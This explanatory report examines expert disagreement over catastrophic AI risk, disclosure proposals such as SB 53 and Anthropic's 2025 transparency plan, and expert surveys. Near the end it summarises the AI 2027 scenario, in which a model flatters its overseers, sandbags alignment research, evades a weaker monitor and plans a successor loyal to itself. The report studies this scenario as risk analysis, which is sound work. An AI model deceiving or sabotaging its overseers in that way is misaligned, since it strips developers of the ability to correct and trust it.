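# Disagreement over catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and what disclosure by developers can settle

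## The disagreement and the argument for disclosure

Catastrophic risk from advanced AI is the chance that AI systems cause very large harm, or help people to cause it. Most of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them. The usual worries are biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, uses the term more strictly, for cases where nobody controls the systems and there is no clear path to regaining control.

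Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and how soon it might happen, but governments still have to decide what to do. One influential proposal is to first require developers to publicly disclose their safety practices and test results, then use that evidence to decide whether to regulate further.

### Whether, when, and what to do meanwhile

Arguments about AI risk often treat three questions as one: whether AI could cause a catastrophe, when it might, and what governments should do before the first two are answered. A person's answer to one is a poor guide to their answers to the others.

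Someone can think that AI will quite possibly do terrible harm one day and still see no great urgency. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reported that a skeptical group and a worried group gave fairly similar odds of AI doing severe damage to humanity at some point in the next thousand years. But the two groups' odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

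People with very different expectations about AI can still agree on policy. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, two sets of writers compared their views. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, while the *AI as Normal Technology* pair expects gradual change, like that brought by electricity or the internet. Both groups agreed that frontier developers should have to be open about their safety measures, that independent auditors should regularly evaluate their systems, and that whistleblowers need stronger protection.

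A policy can make sense under several forecasts. A rule that imposes little burden may be worth having even if the risk is only 1%, and a badly designed rule may be worth opposing even if the risk is 20%. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Disclosure appeals to people on both sides of the forecasting dispute partly because it seems to let governments act early without committing to much.

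### What counts as a catastrophe

Some of the apparent disagreement is over what counts as "catastrophic". Serious work on AI risk includes thresholds as different as fifty deaths and the death of a tenth of humanity (some 800 million people), so a probability means little until the reader knows which threshold it refers to.

Five definitions matter most here. One is in California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish safety information. Its text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives two more, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a fourth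 when they surveyed 272 experts for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The fifth is the definition of existential catastrophe that Rosenberg and colleagues gave their forecasters.

| Definition | Harm to people | Other harm that also qualifies | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" (AGORA) | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
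| LEAP, major harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion in damage | AI drives the event, before the end of 2050 |
| LEAP, global catastrophe (Forecasting Research Institute) | Within five years, deaths exceed 10% of the population living when the period began | None | AI-related; forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| MIT and Queensland, catastrophic harm (MIT) | For example, more than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms | 2025 to 2030 |
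| Existential catastrophe (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Extinction, or a population below 1 million for at least a million years | A world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years | Begins before 2100 |

The rows pair deaths and financial losses differently. SB 53 pairs 50 casualties with $1 billion, LEAP's smaller event pairs 50 deaths with $100 billion, and the MIT study pairs a million deaths with the same $100 billion. An AI-assisted outbreak that killed 10,000 people would easily pass the first two casualty thresholds but fall far short of the MIT study's, though it might well qualify there on cost. Estimates vary widely with the threshold. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance to the smaller event by 2050 and, even assuming rapid AI progress, 5% to the larger one.

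SB 53 also differs in that it defines a risk rather than an event. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's work must materially contribute to the harm. The legislature excluded harm from information that a model provides if the public could find it in substantially similar form from a source other than another such model. A terrorist who used a chatbot to find such information faster would therefore not automatically bring the chatbot's developer within the definition.

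The existential definition is narrower than many people who use the phrase intend. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Josh Rosenberg explained that the team first wanted something closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They could not find satisfying criteria for judging whether those things had happened. As a result, a permanent AI takeover that left a few billion people alive in a large economy would not count.

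### The documents

Safety frameworks, system cards and incident reports carry most of the weight in the argument for disclosure.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such frameworks by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. SB 53 uses the term "frontier AI framework".

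Most of these plans revolve around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the developer promises to act. One of Anthropic's thresholds, in the version METR examined, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds (an undergraduate science degree, say) to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around its thresholds a developer typically sets out:

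- which tests it will run, and when
- how it will protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from thieves
- what safeguards it will put on use
- under what conditions it would stop deployment or development

The contents are far from uniform. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

A system card describes one model, unlike a framework, which describes a company's procedure. The developer writes the card and publishes it with the model, reporting the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it applied. SB 53 requires large developers to publish much the same material in a "transparency report": summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet this requirement by putting the information in its system card.

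Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model to the public, and by then they may have been using the model for some time. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They propose that developers disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safety measures apply to them and who governs their use. Some of this could go into public system cards and the rest into private periodic reports to regulators. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all call for such reports in some form.

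An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm. SB 53 prescribes a short report that gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Frontier developers must file these reports with California's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public may file them too. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials see them first and the public learns of their contents only indirectly, unlike with a framework or a system card. Companies sometimes also publish accounts of incidents voluntarily, in whatever form they choose.

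### How two opponents arrived at transparency

The argument for disclosure took shape after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger measure, the contested AI safety bill SB 1047, in September 2024. A few weeks later, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME. Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center. Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) at OpenAI, and then became head of the AI Futures Project. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

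Ball and Kokotajlo had disagreed about SB 1047 and wrote that they still did, but both were deeply uncertain about where AI was going. They noted that forecasts for the next decade ranged from an advance comparable to the invention of word processing to machines smarter and more generally capable than people. The research that might narrow this range increasingly took place inside a few companies, which rarely published it. AI companies said that policy should come out of democratic deliberation, and Ball and Kokotajlo answered that nobody can deliberate about a technology without knowing what its developers are building. Without that knowledge, the public might back ill-informed laws or do nothing when a response was merited.

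They proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment. A company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan, without revealing how it achieved it. A federal body could relay this without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They would publish their safety cases, which explain why a model will behave as intended or at least will not cause a catastrophe. The safety cases could be redacted where necessary and would not need a regulator's approval. The last measure was protection for whistleblowers, starting from the text in the final version of SB 1047.

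Kokotajlo's group has since gone much further. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends "total research transparency" as part of a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Nearly all algorithms, experiments and training runs would be made public immediately, but model weights would not. The main aim is still to help governments and companies make better decisions. The group argues that without public access, the only experts with current knowledge available to officials would be employees of the companies they were trying to regulate. It accepts that leaks would be a real drawback, and guesses very roughly that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak.

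Newsom, meanwhile, had asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) delivered it in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They acknowledged that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm and recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules intended to produce information about risks. Their motto was "trust but verify". They did not want to rely on company documents alone, so alongside publication requirements they asked for third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. SB 53 was an attempt to turn these recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

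### Anthropic's proposal

On July 7, 2025, three weeks after the California report, Anthropic published its own version. Anthropic makes the Claude models and would have to follow the rules it was proposing. The central passage of Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) begins, "Views differ on whether and when AI models could pose catastrophic risks." Disclosure, the company continued, could help supply the evidence on which policymakers would decide whether "further regulation is warranted". The proposal has six elements:

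- The rules would cover only the largest developers. As examples of a cut-off, Anthropic mentioned annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.
- Each of these developers would need a Secure Development Framework, Anthropic's term for a safety framework. It would have to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from models acting autonomously in ways their developers did not intend.
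- The developer would publish the framework on its website, with reasonable redactions, and certify that it was complying.
- It would publish a system card when it deployed a model, summarizing the tests, results and safeguards, and update the card after any substantial revision of the model.
- Lying about compliance would be illegal. Existing whistleblower protections would then cover an employee who exposed the lie.
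- The standards would start out light and flexible, and change as developers and governments agreed on better practice.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for stopping there. It thought rigid government standards would be counterproductive because agreed safety standards and thorough evaluation methods could take "months to years" to develop, and evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also noted that leading developers already published frameworks voluntarily. A law would keep developers from withdrawing these disclosures later, as their models became more powerful.

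The proposal would require less of developers than its forerunner, and would require it later. Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public to hear of a dangerous capability when the developer first saw it, whereas Anthropic's system card is due at deployment. Anthropic's list also left out mandatory outside testing and incident reports, both of which are in the California recommendations. Anthropic changed its position in 2026, but its July 2025 reasoning remains the clearest short statement of the case for disclosing first and regulating later.

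### The argument in five steps

Anthropic's two sentences assume a good deal. If disclosure is to tell policymakers whether more regulation is warranted, five things have to be true, at least to a useful degree. (Disclosure may be worth having even if some of them fail, for instance because it holds companies to their promises. What would suffer is the claim that it can settle the question of regulation.)

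1. The disagreement is partly about facts. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is something a test could show. How much trust to place in a long theoretical argument about superhuman AI is not, and neither is how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster medical research. The more the dispute turns on matters of this second sort, the less any document can do to narrow it.

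2. Developers hold those facts. Bengio and colleagues list things that companies know and outsiders often do not: what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during development, how it performed on internal evaluations. Companies also have systems more capable than any they have released. But some relevant facts lie elsewhere, such as how hard it is to grow a virus in a makeshift laboratory, or how well a power company defends its network.

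3. The documents convey them accurately. That takes honesty, and redactions that do not remove the important part. It also takes tests that measure what they claim to measure, because a developer can report a misleading result in perfectly good faith.

4. Policymakers can interpret the documents and act on them. Somebody in government has to be able to read a system card critically, and has to have both the legal power and the political support to respond. It would also help to know beforehand what finding would justify new rules. Anthropic's announcement named none.

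5. There is time to do so. A developer has to run the tests and publish, officials have to absorb the results, and a legislature has to pass something, all before the harm in question arrives. Here "when" returns as a practical matter: a schedule that is comfortable if dangerous capabilities are twenty years away may be useless if they are two years away.

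## What surveys of experts find

Surveys show how much experts disagree, and respondents' written reasons give some idea of whether disclosing developers' test results would reduce that disagreement.

Two expert panels gave very different estimates of catastrophic risk from AI. In one, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow. In the other, experts gave an average chance of at least 10% to catastrophic harm from each of 18 AI risks over nearly the same period. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the panels were asked, though probably not all of it.

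### LEAP's forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the ninth wave of its LEAP survey between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance to the smaller of the survey's two harm events (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050). The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. This ranking slightly complicates the argument for disclosure by developers. Anthropic's proposed frameworks would cover weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously in unintended ways. If a utility installs an AI system badly and the grid fails, the utility has many of the relevant facts.

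For the larger event, the global catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the forecasters answered separately for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
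|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference between the columns as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is closer to twelvefold, and the figures are much smaller.

For comparison, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about two-thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

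In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a disaster was to reach the 10% mark. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before a disaster that large occurred. No system card could settle this disagreement, because it is about how governments behave.

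Two other questions in the wave deal with slower harms. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. The other question concerned cybercrime, for which the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion by 2031. The cybercrime forecasts may be the most useful for judging the panel, because the FBI will publish figures to compare them with long before 2050.

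### The MIT and Queensland study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, which collects judgments in repeated anonymous rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025, with reasons if they wished. In October the researchers showed them everyone else's ratings and reasons, without names, and let them revise their own. They repeated this in November. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to eminent colleagues. Repetition is meant to clear up disagreements that come only from reading a definition differently, so any disagreement that remains after all three rounds is more likely to be real.

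The experts considered 24 risks, from unfair discrimination to AI-assisted weapons, and each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that companies and governments would add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and again assuming that they would make sensible, cost-effective efforts ("pragmatic mitigations").

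Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the figures for the five risks with the highest expected severity, with 95% confidence intervals for the first column:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
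| Centralization of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics among developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | between 5% and 10% |

Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high joint probability from the estimates for the 18 risks, because they didn't ask experts for one and the risks are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone synthesize a pathogen could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If the overlap were complete, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single estimate, about 21.5%.

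Another reason for caution is that no risk fell below 5%, even with mitigations. The 24 risks include exposure to toxic content and AI systems that work less well for some groups of people. These are real harms, but a 5% chance that either one causes harm on the scale of a million deaths within five years seems very high. The estimates may be high partly because catastrophe could also mean the collapse of democratic norms or privacy, and partly because people who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each. If the response format did raise the estimates, the ranking of the risks is more reliable than the percentages.

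### Why the numbers differ so much

Much of the difference between the two surveys' results comes from their thresholds for catastrophe. In LEAP, a global catastrophe is an event that kills some 800 million people or more. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe is an event that causes either a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial damage. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. An event can therefore count as a catastrophe in this study if it does only about ten times the financial damage that some risks already do each year.

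LEAP's smaller event makes a fairer comparison because it has the same $100 billion threshold. If such an event happens by 2050, LEAP's experts give a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and, on the natural reading of the result, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying that 25% by the 62% chance of the event happening by 2050 gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, though the result is only approximate because both figures are medians. The Delphi panel's highest figure for a single risk was 21.5% by 2030. This is less than twice the LEAP figure, whereas the previous comparison showed a gap of more than two hundredfold.

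Some disagreement probably remains. LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths, caused by AI in any way, and the Delphi scale would class that toll as only "substantial". LEAP's figure should therefore be the higher of the two, but it is lower. Intangible harms might explain this, because a slow concentration of power counts as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale but hardly fits LEAP's term "event".

The choice of average also affects the results. LEAP reports medians and the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high estimates can raise considerably. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is almost 10%. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was, their answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

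The scenarios also differ in what they fix, since LEAP's specify how fast the technology advances and leave the policy response open, while the Delphi scenarios do the reverse. "Business as usual" is therefore a forecast of what will happen only if one thinks that companies and governments will do nothing more about AI before 2030.

Finally, the two teams asked different people. Experts on the Delphi panel needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. Some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people invited through the two recruitment channels the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues concede that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers, and that people rating only their own specialty may worry most. They also note that in long-range forecasting, subject experts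 often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than superforecasters do.

Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap to their more lenient definition of catastrophe. The definition is probably the largest factor but, given what they say about their panel, unlikely to be the only one.

Their account of where the experts still disagreed after three rounds supports the first step of the argument for disclosure, that the dispute is partly about facts. In their view, disagreement about who is exposed to a risk was mostly factual and could in principle be resolved by better evidence, while disagreement about who should be responsible was mostly about values. On severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. Cybercrime has historical rates to start from, but risks such as misalignment (AI systems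 pursuing goals their developers did not intend) do not. The likelihood of catastrophe is still a factual question, but there is little data on it, and a developer's test results could supply some.

### Does familiarity with safety research explain the disagreement?

One explanation for the disagreement is that skeptics have not read the arguments. Field (2025) tested this explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or roughly ten people, were safety researchers.

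The participants rated how well they knew several concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals were. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The paper's abstract misstates the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Another concept was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors. Of the participants who knew this concept, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AI systems, compared with 41% of the rest.

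Field found that experts' opinions fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool and think its catastrophic risks are overstated, while others see future AI as an agent that may resist control. Those who knew AI safety concepts tended to hold the second view. He suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from rejecting its premises.

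The data do not establish that learning about AI safety makes experts more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was -0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry could easily be the cause instead, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers came from a single AI safety fellowship, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics. In a sample this small, a few people who know a lot about safety and are very worried could produce much of a weak correlation.

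A strong correlation would not show who was right either. Believers in astrology presumably know more astrological terms than astronomers do. The more worried participants also knew slightly less about some of the mathematics of machine learning, so a skeptic could just as easily argue that they worry because they do not understand how the systems work.

The study included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't discuss existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between readings were too small to count as an effect. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the warnings might have changed opinions more.

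Respondents agreed more than the two clusters suggest. About 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wastes time, but 43% thought the risks were overstated. Quite a few respondents must hold both views, which are consistent because a risk can be overstated and still deserve concern.

### Earlier surveys, and one from November 2026

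The AI Impacts survey of 2023 was for some time the usual source for claims about what AI researchers believe. Its 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences or journals, and 1,321 of them answered the extinction question described above. The survey is now three years old and predates most of the systems discussed in current arguments, but it is still useful for showing how much results depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an evening event about AI and extinction are an unusual group, though the changed wording, the multiple-choice format and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed to the difference.

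Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey from the summer of 2024, in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that existential risk was not the main worry for most of these researchers. This does not contradict the 2023 survey, because someone can put a 5% chance on human extinction and still name disinformation as their biggest worry, since it is happening now. An open question measures what comes to mind first, and the team said that the value of the answers did not lie in their predictive power.

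In the same survey, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should develop as fast as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results should not be read as a trend, because opposing maximum speed is a much weaker position than wanting a slowdown, and "slowing or stopping" combines two very different policies. People may also want a slowdown because of concerns about jobs or the concentration of power, so the newer result is poor evidence of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

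### Individual estimates

Individual researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe get more attention than surveys, and they span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who considers it effectively zero.

Several estimates from current and former employees of frontier companies became public in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two more estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave a greater than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Marcus Williams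 of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

These numbers are hard to compare because Hubinger and Nanda gave lower bounds, Irving set no date, and Williams's figure applies only if governments and companies do nothing. They are also a poor sample of opinion inside the companies, since news outlets are unlikely to report that a researcher thinks the risk is 0.1%.

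Even so, they bear on what disclosure could achieve. Hubinger, Nanda and Williams work inside companies that hold much of the unpublished evidence. They would be unlikely to worry this much if that evidence pointed clearly to safety, and many more of their colleagues would probably say the same if it pointed clearly to disaster. Most likely, what the companies know today leaves plenty of room for judgment, and publishing it would leave the public with much of the same uncertainty.

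Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told CBS News in 2025 that the chance of AI taking over was perhaps 10 to 20%, but called this "just a wild guess". Most such estimates are also guesses that express how worried someone is, rather than results of a calculation.

### Objections to the surveys, and replies

Critics of the 2023 survey objected mainly to its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized it for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction, and reported the complaint that speculation about the far future distracts from discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from an existential-risk perspective.

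In the survey's defense, the organizers worded the extinction question in several ways, and respondents typed in their own numbers, so anyone could enter zero. They also recruited from six conferences and journals, up from two in their previous survey, and respondents from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest. But Dietterich's refusal points to a problem that better wording alone cannot fix. If people who reject a survey's premise decline to take it, the sample will be more worried than the field, and nobody can tell from the responses by how much.

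Selection bias is a problem for nearly all this research. Saeri and colleagues defend their use of specialists on the ground that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a reasonable defense of the ranking but a weaker one of the probabilities. LEAP handles the problem better by also putting its questions to superforecasters, whose reputations rest on accuracy. They gave the 50-death event a higher probability than the experts' 62%, so the experts' estimate is hard to attribute to an unusually worried sample. But 50 deaths in 25 years is a low threshold, and the agreement is little evidence about the likelihood of much larger disasters.

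The wording of LEAP's scenarios is also open to dispute. The rapid scenario combines cognitive and physical abilities, so neither it nor the slow scenario fits the view that AI will outperform the best scientists by 2030 while robots still struggle with housework. Yet many of the worrying routes to catastrophe, such as cyberattacks, need no robots. Forecasters may also take "rapid" as a hint that the answer should be large. The institute defends its conditional questions on the grounds that they partly isolate how much risk comes from fast progress, whereas a single overall forecast would mix that with each person's guess about the speed of progress.

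The split also allows a rough estimate of how much evidence about capabilities could change a forecast. The median expert's figures for 2050 are 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts these figures, treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, and thinks rapid progress 20% likely should put the risk at 1.8%. If developers' disclosures then convinced that person that rapid progress was 80% likely, the estimate would rise to 4.2%. Even this very large change of mind about AI progress would only slightly more than double the estimate, while the estimates of the skeptical and worried groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied differed by a factor of more than 100.

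## AI 2027, AI as Normal Technology and the positions around them

If beliefs about the pace of AI progress explain only part of the gap between skeptical and worried forecasters, much of the rest must come from their beliefs about what fast progress would lead to. Two works published two weeks apart in April 2025 give the best-known answers. "AI 2027" is a month-by-month story in which a company loses control of its AI systems in 2027. "AI as Normal Technology" is an essay arguing that change will be gradual.

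### How *AI 2027* gets from coding assistants to loss of control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. OpenBrain is racing a Chinese rival and several American ones, and it uses each improved model to help build the next.

The key number is the research multiplier, which is how many weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress OpenBrain makes in one week with AI's help.

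| Date in the story | Multiplier | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 codes quickly but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute usefully |
| September 2027 | 50 | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human |

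In AI 2027, the research multiplier rises far more slowly than the labor behind it. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but other bottlenecks limit the speedup in algorithmic research to four times. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of ordinary progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress by about (10 + 1) / 2, or a little over five times. The acceleration also stops once research reaches hard limits. If ordinary research would reach them after five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

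In AI 2027, humans lose control of AI because of how OpenBrain trains its models. Most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks, and only a small part aims to make the models honest. Outside areas such as coding, where answers are easy to check, the training rewards answers that only look honest along with honest ones because it cannot distinguish them. Agent-3 learns to tell people what they want to hear. Agent-4 comes to want to continue its research and gain influence, understands that OpenBrain wants something else, and works against the company. It deliberately does poor work on the alignment research that might expose it and plans to build a successor loyal to itself.

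Agent-3 supervises Agent-4 but is less capable and cannot follow its reasoning, which no longer takes the form of English text. The researchers find warning signs. Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been failing on purpose, and probes of its internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception, though the probes also give false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the managers point out that the Chinese company is two months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other, OpenBrain slows down and humans keep control.

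In AI 2027, nearly all of this happens out of public view. OpenBrain keeps its best models for internal use. It had agreed to share models with British government testers before deployment, but it defined deployment as external release, so the testers learn nothing about the internal models. The public first hears of Agent-4 from a leaked memo. The system cards in Anthropic's 2025 proposal would probably not have helped, since a developer would have to publish one only at deployment.

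AI 2027 is less of a prediction than many readers assumed. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later, and they thought the pace in 2027 could be up to five times slower or faster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each extra detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly, so it is fairer to judge the scenario by its mechanism than by its exact dates. The authors also identify a step in the scenario that might fail. If the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice, and the authors would be more optimistic.

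### Why *AI as Normal Technology* expects slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can shape, rather than something like a separate species. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

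*AI as Normal Technology* starts from the premise that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the path from invention to impact into four stages: a method, such as the large language model; a product, such as a code editor; early adoption by individuals; and adaptation, when organizations and laws change to suit the technology. Progress at the first stage does little to speed up the other three. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are plain.

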